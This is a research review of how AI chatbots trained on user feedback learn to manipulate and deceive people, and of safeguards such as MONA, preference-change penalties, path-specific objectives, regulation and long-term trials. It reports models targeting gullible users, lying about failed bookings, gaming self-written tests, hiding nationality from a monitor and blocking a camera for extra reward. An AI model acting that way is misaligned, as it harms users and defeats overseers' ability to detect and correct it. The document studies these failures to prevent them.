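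The chatbot could also learn whom to target from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up test, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because a safety-trained model takes extra care with someone described as gullible. In another test, both groups opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

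Half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, and that proportion matters when the cue is weak. With the invented ratings above, encouragement is worth the risk only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 56%. A user who shows a cue found in 75% of gameable users and 20% of the rest has a 79% chance of being gameable if the two groups are equal in size, but only a 7% chance if gameable users are 2% of the population. Targeting a very small group therefore probably requires a clear cue, which a memory feature could easily supply.

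### What safety data and judges achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every training cycle. The examples came from two public collections in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that judged conversations against written principles and another that trained the chatbot to avoid whatever GPT-4o-mini had removed. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

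In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began asking users whether they really wanted to make the trip, for example because of the weather in New York, which let it avoid the request without an obvious lie. The judge often failed to flag this, although its instructions said that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it counted as deception. Such a filter changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so the highest-rated behaviour left in the data may be harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

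In therapy-talk, the judge did recognise most of the harmful conversations, and those it missed were much milder. The chatbot still learned from these borderline cases to produce harmful replies, and the judge then had to remove a large share of its conversations in every cycle.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the manipulation. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer to match the user's guess and whether it praises a piece of work more when the user likes it. They also measured how often the model completed sentences in a toxic way. Scores often barely moved, even for chatbots trained with only gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were the same as the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the chatbot almost as harmful in therapy-talk, so a developer relying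 on these tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The tests missed the behaviour because nothing in a quiz question suggests that the user could be manipulated. A judge that read conversations like those used in training was better at catching open encouragement and extreme agreement, but it still missed subtle steering. Outsiders usually can't run this check because they don't have the training conversations.

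Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. The chatbot nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Such reasoning may mislead anyone who relies on it to monitor a model. But it is weak evidence about the model's intentions, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the reply, and the prompt pressed the chatbot hard to justify itself.

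### Winning customers, voters and followers

Rewards other than ratings can also favour deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from real news articles. For each source text, 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

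GPT-4o checked the messages against the source texts for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
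| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more contests and spread less disinformation.

The best-known figures from this work are relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes in the paper's table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Its misleading sales pitches rose by about 40%, from roughly 9 to 13 out of 1,024. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama trained only to imitate winning pitches, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with text feedback. With imitation alone, deceptive marketing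 rose by 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect seems real for some kinds of deception, but it depends on the simulated audience.

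People also compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This is evidence that success with the simulated audience can carry over to people, but it doesn't show that deception won them over. Misleading pitches became only 0.3 percentage points more common, so even if each extra one had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain very little of the gain of about 6 points. The model mostly became more persuasive in other ways, while also becoming slightly more deceptive.

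### The ability to persuade

A manipulative model does more damage if it is good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

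Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13. In a later experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unlimited version.

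The effects also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore had little lasting effect, but the study did not test the effect of talking to the same AI every day for a year.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so their results show what a model can do when asked. They don't show whether training on user feedback makes a model try to persuade people unasked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on experiments in the US, the UK and India, makes the same distinction by measuring "efficacy" separately from "propensity", since a model could score high on one and low on the other.

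*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in six multi-agent settings and found no stable, model-specific tendency to manipulate. The prompt made the most difference when models could influence others through promises, while task difficulty mattered most when they relied on factual claims. The experiments varied the prompts but not the training, so they can't show what these models would learn from feedback. They do suggest that testing a model in one setting is a poor way to predict how it will behave in others.

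In the attitude experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to. False claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. If users can't notice false claims, training a model on their ratings won't teach it to avoid making them.

### How well the evidence holds up

The strongest reason to doubt the chatbot experiments is that simulated users gave all the ratings, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues accept that some of their set-ups are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably leave the user happier. They reply that their argument needs only a few real users who reward harmful replies. That is reasonable for flattery and for lies that users can't detect. It is less certain that real conversations would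 show which users those are as clearly as the simulated notes did.

Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people who judged their factual answers and code. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew also fits this pattern, though several changes to training may have contributed to the flattery.

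*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots in a live product whose developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up clicks or continued conversations. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model predicting those clicks would reward flattery. Users also often skipped rating early clarifying questions, which put useful questions at a disadvantage. The developers used these predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies. The paper confirms that real feedback has weaknesses that training could exploit, but it does not show a chatbot learning to target vulnerable people.

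The chatbots that learned to target users had 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for larger, newer models. Newer models have had more safety training, which might prevent the drift, but they are also better at working out what a particular user wants to hear. There seems to be no published replication on a leading 2026 model, although one could have gone unnoticed.

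### Which results need a long horizon

Of these experiments, only the recommender's strategy depends on a long horizon, because it gives up clicks early to gain more later. Action-advice is an intermediate case, because the chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, and the user's later rating depends on how that turned out. Therapy-talk and political-questions lasted one turn, and El and Zou rewarded single messages. A model trained only on ratings of single replies can therefore also learn to game feedback.

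Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe. The recommender simulation is too simple to show whether longer horizons make chatbots more harmful, so that concern is supported more by theory than by experiment.

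A longer horizon could even remove some of the behaviour seen here. A traveller who is told something false about a booking will find out at the airport, so counting later ratings could discourage the lie, as hindsight feedback did in the television example. Encouraging a gambler is harder to correct this way, because the user may keep giving high ratings for months, and someone who loses their savings may stop using the app without leaving a bad rating for the training data.

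## Limiting the incentive to influence users

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helps only when a judge recognises the harm. Developers can instead reduce what a model gains by influencing people. They can shorten the horizon over which training counts rewards, change the reward, withhold credit for reward that comes through changes in the user, or restrict the product.

### A short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

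Counting only each session's rating removes a tutor's reason to discourage students, but it also removes the reason to give hints. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the protection of a short horizon without losing the foresight. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, works like this:

1. The model takes one step, such as a reply or a whole tutoring session.
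2. It receives the immediate reward $r^I$, such as the student's rating.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how useful the step will be later and adds an approval score $r^A$.
4. Training makes the step more likely if the two add up to a high score. Rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

The policy therefore aims for

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)\right].$$

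In the homework example, handing over the answer gets a rating of 0.9 in the first session, while hints and discouragement each get 0.6. If a teacher acting as overseer adds 0.5 for hints and nothing for the other two, hints score highest, at 1.1. The teacher doesn't need to recognise the discouragement as part of a plan to lower the student's expectations, as long as they see no benefit in it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, using the definition of a control incentive from *Agent Incentives*. The model still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, for instance by making a discouraging lecture sound kind. MONA is a remedy for multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns undeserved reward through at least two steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't stop a model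 from flattering users in single replies. MONA would therefore have done little about most of the chatbots that learned to game simulated users' ratings, because their conversations lasted only one or two turns.

The paper tests MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward if the code passes those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

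In the second environment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. The third environment is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block a camera and push in a second box for extra reward, but an agent trained with MONA didn't.

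These results show that MONA can remove a strategy without anyone having to detect it. None of the tests involved a person whose beliefs changed over months. The loan test comes fairly close, because its first step shapes how a later reader judges the facts.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decision after reading the rewritten application, the hidden signals came back. They therefore consider foresight feedback safer than hindsight feedback for very capable future systems. But a person reading the chatbot's reply may not know whether a television has 8K resolution, which hindsight would reveal. A developer might reasonably use hindsight to check facts and foresight to judge attempts to change what someone wants.

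MONA limits how well a model can perform. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. A model trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. An AI tutor trained this way could likewise miss an unusual teaching method that works. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

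A weak overseer could reduce performance more. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared approval methods in the grid environment. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. The best run with a learned overseer also had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of the gap may come from too little training.

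### How selection can restore the long horizon

A developer can set the discount factor to zero, so that each model counts only its present reward, and still favour models that influence users over the long term. Krueger and colleagues showed how this happens with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose earlier behaviour has made its present situation easier scores well and gets copied. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, which for a chatbot include its users.

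They tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore defect, so cooperation is a sign that later rewards have influenced training. Standard learners almost always defected without the copying step, but when it was added, learners in large populations often cooperated, even though their own discount factor was still zero.

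This could also happen without copying. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever they were shown, so the experiment measures how population-based training increases this effect, not how large the effect is in real readers.

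A chat company could create the same kind of outer loop without noticing. Suppose it trains twenty AI tutors on single-session ratings and each month keeps the ones whose students return most often. This selects tutors for their effects over a month, whatever discount factor the engineers set. Ordinary A/B tests compare fewer versions, so they select less strongly, but their effect is in the same direction. To keep the horizon short, the company would also have to avoid choosing versions based on later changes in their users.

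Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender. For an AI tutor, it would mean giving the student a different model each evening, which would make it harder to build on the previous lesson.

### Penalising changes in preferences

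A developer who needs the long horizon can change the reward instead. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a new system would change people's preferences and penalising changes that differ from those under a policy the developer trusts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on past records to infer each user's preferences from their choices, and to predict how those preferences will develop.
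2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender.
3. Simulate them with the trusted policy, which supplies the baseline.
4. Train the recommender to offer items that users would value under both sets of preferences.

If $x_t$ describes the item a user picks and $u_t$ their preferences at that time, its value to them is $x_t^\top u_t$. The measure of unwanted change is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

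where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ stands for the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. $D$ is large when people like what they get only because the recommender has changed them.

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: the user's starting preferences and the preferences the user would develop after seeing random recommendations. The table gives total value over ten steps with simulated users.

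| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty cut $D$, measured against the random baseline, from 8.58 to 0.71. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. The short-horizon recommender also moved users away from both baselines, though less than the long-horizon one did.

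Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. The researchers also trained recommenders with a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded histories of ten choices each. The penalised recommender again scored higher, with a true total across the three measures of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. A developer relying on the learned model would rank the two correctly but underestimate the harm from the unpenalised recommender, whose total the model estimated at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

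### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine which tutor scores higher. Consider the homework student from the fourth session on. Suppose a student who has had ordinary teaching by then would rate hints at 1.0 and copied answers at 0.3. The score below is the current rating minus half its difference from the baseline rating.

| Tutor | Current rating | Rating by starting preferences | Rating by preferences after teaching | Score with starting baseline | Score with teaching baseline |
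|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gives hints | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Discourages, then hands over answers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

When the baseline is starting preferences, the penalty is largest for the good tutor, and the discouraging tutor scores highest. Using ordinary teaching as the baseline instead makes the good tutor score highest by a wide margin. Increasing the penalty doesn't fix the problem with the starting-preferences baseline, because a penalty large enough to stop the discouragement makes handing over answers the best policy.

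The method infers preferences from people's choices or ratings, which is part of the problem. Learning algebra may lead the student to rate hints higher, and the formula counts the higher rating as a change in taste.

Random recommendations make some sense as a baseline for a news feed, but a chatbot that writes random replies is not a useful model of normal life. A company could use its own previous chatbot as the baseline, but then each version could shift users a little further than the last without a large penalty. For a school tutor, teachers and parents seem better placed than the company to choose the baseline, and the student should also have a say. Adults could choose for themselves from a few baselines described in plain words. Any of these choices requires a judgement about how people ought to develop, so the company should at least publish the baseline it uses.

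### Giving no credit for changes in the user

Penalizing every change discourages good changes as well as bad ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the model no credit for reward it earns through certain changes, without punishing those changes.

Picture a diagram with four points: the tutor's reply, the student's skill, the student's expectations and the rating. Arrows run from the reply to both skill and expectations, and from each of those to the rating. Another arrow runs from skill to expectations, because a student who improves may start to expect more. The developer marks expectations as "delicate", meaning that it's hard to specify which values are good and easy to do harm by changing them deliberately. Training then ignores the two arrows that lead into expectations. It calculates the reward as if expectations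 had developed the way they would have under some default action:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[U\big(a,\,Z_{\bar a}\big)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the return, $a$ the tutor's action, $\bar a$ the default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ the expectations that would follow from the default.

In this calculation, the discouraging tutor's rating from the fourth session on falls from 1.0 to 0.9, because a student with ordinary expectations would rate a copied answer at 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.95, the tutor's return drops from 18.86 to 17.14, below the 18.0 for handing over answers. The tutor that gives hints still has a return of 18.86 if the higher ratings come entirely from skill. If the developer marks skill as delicate too, the rating for hints never rises above 0.6 and the best policy is to hand over answers.

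Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent gets no credit for clearing the way, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to the change even though it has no incentive to cause it.

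They also tested the method on the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, removing its incentive to change users' interests. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if the model's ordinary behaviour does little accidental harm, which may not be true for a lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night.

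The calculation also requires knowing what the student would have expected after a different reply. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't show this beyond a single step. A developer has to simulate it or make further assumptions, so any error in the simulated student affects the safeguard as well as the training.

### When influence is the benefit

Teaching and helping someone build an exercise habit are both forms of influence. Persuading a person with a persistent cough to see a doctor works by changing what they believe. Suppose 20% of people with that cough would go anyway, and a clear explanation raises this to 60%. If a developer marks beliefs as delicate, the assistant is trained as if 20% will go whatever it writes, so training gives it no incentive to explain well. MONA handles this case better because a doctor acting as overseer can read the explanation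 and approve it.

Carroll and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared objectives for users whose preferences can change. The objectives that reliably avoided bad influence often allowed the system to do almost nothing. A useful safeguard must therefore distinguish manipulation from other influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes four considerations: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it causes harm.

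The first of these can't distinguish the two tutors, because both earn the same ratings by changing the student. Intent doesn't reliably distinguish them either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition under which a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective. But a tutor may have come to discourage students only because training reinforced those replies, without any such reasoning or planning, and the student would still learn no algebra.

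Covertness is a better sign of manipulation, but the same paper points out that guilt trips are manipulative even when they are obvious. A tutor that writes "After all the help I've given you, you're going to quit?" is manipulating the student openly. Harm matters most, but a developer who could measure all of it could include it in the reward and would hardly need the other tests.

Consent distinguishes the two tutors if the student knows what they are agreeing to. Some students would choose a tutor that withholds answers, but hardly anyone would agree to one that lowers their expectations to improve its ratings. An agreement to "personalised study help" could cover both, so the tutor should name the habit it wants to change. It should also ask before it starts, since a student who has already given up on algebra may agree to anything that makes homework quicker. Requiring consent for a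 single piece of advice would be too strict, however, because someone who mentions a cough in passing hasn't asked anyone to persuade them to see a doctor.

Giving reasons openly suits that case better. Krueger and colleagues say that developers shouldn't try to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. The good tutor can tell the student, "I'm leaving this step to you because you'll be on your own in the exam." But the discouraging tutor also gives reasons, and one of them, that few adults do algebra by hand, may be true. A stricter test is whether the argument would still persuade the student if they knew why the tutor was making it. The case for hints passes this test, but the case against algebra looks much weaker once the student learns that lower expectations bring the tutor higher ratings. Someone other than the user should check the facts, because people are bad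 at noticing false claims in a persuasive conversation.

The test of later endorsement is whether the student is glad of the change afterwards. In June, the student who learned from hints would probably say yes, but the discouraged student might too, having come to believe that algebra is pointless. It would help to show both students their exam marks first, and those of others who started at the same level. Even then, their answers would come too late to guide daily training, so endorsement is more useful for checking a sample of users each year. A reasonable rule would be for the tutor to ask for consent before changing a study habit and to give honest reasons for everything else.

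### Rules on companion chatbots

Governments have started to regulate the products directly. Five Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). Under Article 2, the rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China.

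Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes emotional dependence as one of the increasingly prominent risks of AI companion and emotional interaction services. China's Interim Measures for these services require safety assessments, steps against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary in *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

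The rules exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer-service bots. They probably also exclude a tutor that only explains algebra, but may cover one with a friendly personality that chats with the student every evening. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article on regulating these services, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions as imprecise. They also object that the Measures use a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and want a user's mental state to be considered. Considering mental state would fit the experiments in which chatbots learned to target people described as gullible or dependent, who could be of any age.

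California's governor approved the state's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. Legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed.

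The final version of California's companion chatbot law mainly requires operators to disclose that users are talking to a chatbot, maintain protocols against harmful content such as encouragement of suicide, and report to the state every year (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). It also includes protections for minors and allows civil claims (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). None of these duties would stop a company from training a companion chatbot to maximise return visits.

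The law's coverage is also uncertain. It excludes bots used only for customer service and some bots in video games, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may struggle to tell whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion.

Read literally, the abandoned ban on encouraging more use would have stopped a companion from urging a student to come back for one more practice session before an exam, as well as from making the student feel guilty for leaving. The ban on unpredictable rewards was narrower and would have been easier to enforce, because an inspector can check when a product gives out rewards without deciding whether the student should have come back.

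## Testing whether the model serves people over time

Limits on a model's incentives depend on overseers, baselines and simulated users that may be wrong, so someone still has to check how the finished model affects people. Suppose a school is deciding whether to adopt the homework tutor, which its developer has trained on long-term rewards. The school should write down the claimed benefit, choose independent measures, test the tutor in simulation, run a trial with students and keep monitoring it after release. The less expensive stages come first so that the school can skip the rest if the tutor fails.

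### Writing down the claim

A claim such as "the tutor helps students learn" can be tested only if it specifies the users, the comparison, the period, the measure and the size of the benefit. For example, an evaluator could predict that students who use the tutor for a term will score at least three marks more in an unaided algebra exam than students who use last year's version. The evaluator should publish the claim and the planned analysis before collecting any data, so that a developer with a dozen measures can't report only the one that happened to improve.

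Comparing two versions of the tutor shows which is better. The trial also needs a group without an AI tutor to show whether students are better off with either version.

The size of the claimed effect determines how many people the trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

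people. That is about 175 for a difference of 0.3 and 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. A small trial that finds no significant harm may simply have been unable to detect it. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how much harm would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse.

### Measures that training didn't reward

For an AI tutor trained on students' ratings, the main measure could be an exam written by teachers who haven't seen the tutor's lessons. Quizzes can replace the exam only if they meet the conditions for surrogate outcomes. The evaluator should also measure things that could get worse while marks improve, such as how long students try a problem before asking for help.

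Questionnaires and records of behaviour can disagree, so a trial needs both. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Compared with people whose chatbot had no memory, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations didn't report telling it more about themselves, but in the transcripts the number of personal details they shared rose faster from session to session.

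Two weeks after a long break from AI, participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported using it less than the comparison group did, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some of them shared.

### Simulations the model hasn't practised with

The evaluator should next test the tutor with a held-out simulator, built from a different model and different records than those used in training. A tutor that keeps its advantage in this test is ready for a trial with people, but not for release. The tutor should get the same prompt it will have with real students, because Ampersand Tutor scored higher on TutorMoments when it was told about the test.

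Simulation also lets an evaluator replay a conversation with one fact changed. For example, the evaluator could run 1,000 conversation openings twice, giving the model notes that describe a confident student the first time and a dependent one the second. Readers who can't see the notes then compare the replies. The model may reasonably use a gentler tone with the dependent student, but it shouldn't give that student more encouragement to copy answers. The test should also change irrelevant facts, such as the student's favourite colour, because a model can learn to use them as cues for whom to manipulate.

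### A month with people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first long trials, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

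After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, researchers found that voice users ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than text users. The largest difference was about 0.11 on a five-point scale of dependence. But people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot when it used an engaging voice and 4.4 when it used text, and heavier users ended lonelier and more dependent. Adjusting for time removes any effect the voice has by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to release the voice needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the extra use.

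Using the chatbot more may have made the heavy users lonelier, or something else may have caused both their heavy use and their loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking" in five steps. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings. The researchers also randomly assigned emotional or political topics and switched the chatbot's memory on or off. The trial enrolled 2,028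 British adults to talk with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Much of the early advantage was novelty, which faded as people got used to the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more than they had at first. Novelty can also make a model do worse in early tests. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less willing to follow a personalised chatbot's advice after the first session, but those whose chatbot used a profile from a survey largely caught up by the fifth.

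The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded, but they still made people about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This is good evidence against a large average effect within a month, but some people may still have been affected.

Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at each person's trend and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. That figure alone is weak evidence of a problem, because about 25% of people would fall into this group if both trends were random and independent. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

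A chatbot can also affect users' relationships with other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, while a fourth group had no AI conversations. Users of the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

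The trial didn't include those participants' friends and partners, so it can't show how the chatbot affected them. A school could ask teachers and classmates whether students using the tutor still help others and ask questions in class. It would also do better to assign the tutor to whole classes than to individual students, since a student without the tutor may copy from a friend who has it. This requires more students, because those in the same class tend to have similar results.

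### People who leave the trial

These trials differ widely in how many people they kept.

| Trial | Length | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 2,539 | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,996 | 91% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | 625 | 86% with the long break, 74% with the short one |

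Dropout can make a harmful assistant look helpful. Suppose 600 students gain five marks from a tutor and 400 lose five, so the average gain is one mark. If half of those who lost marks leave before the exam, the average gain among the rest is 2.5 marks. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which could have removed people who had tired of the chatbot. Surveys of current users similarly miss people who have quit. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used a social chatbot more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using it at follow-up.

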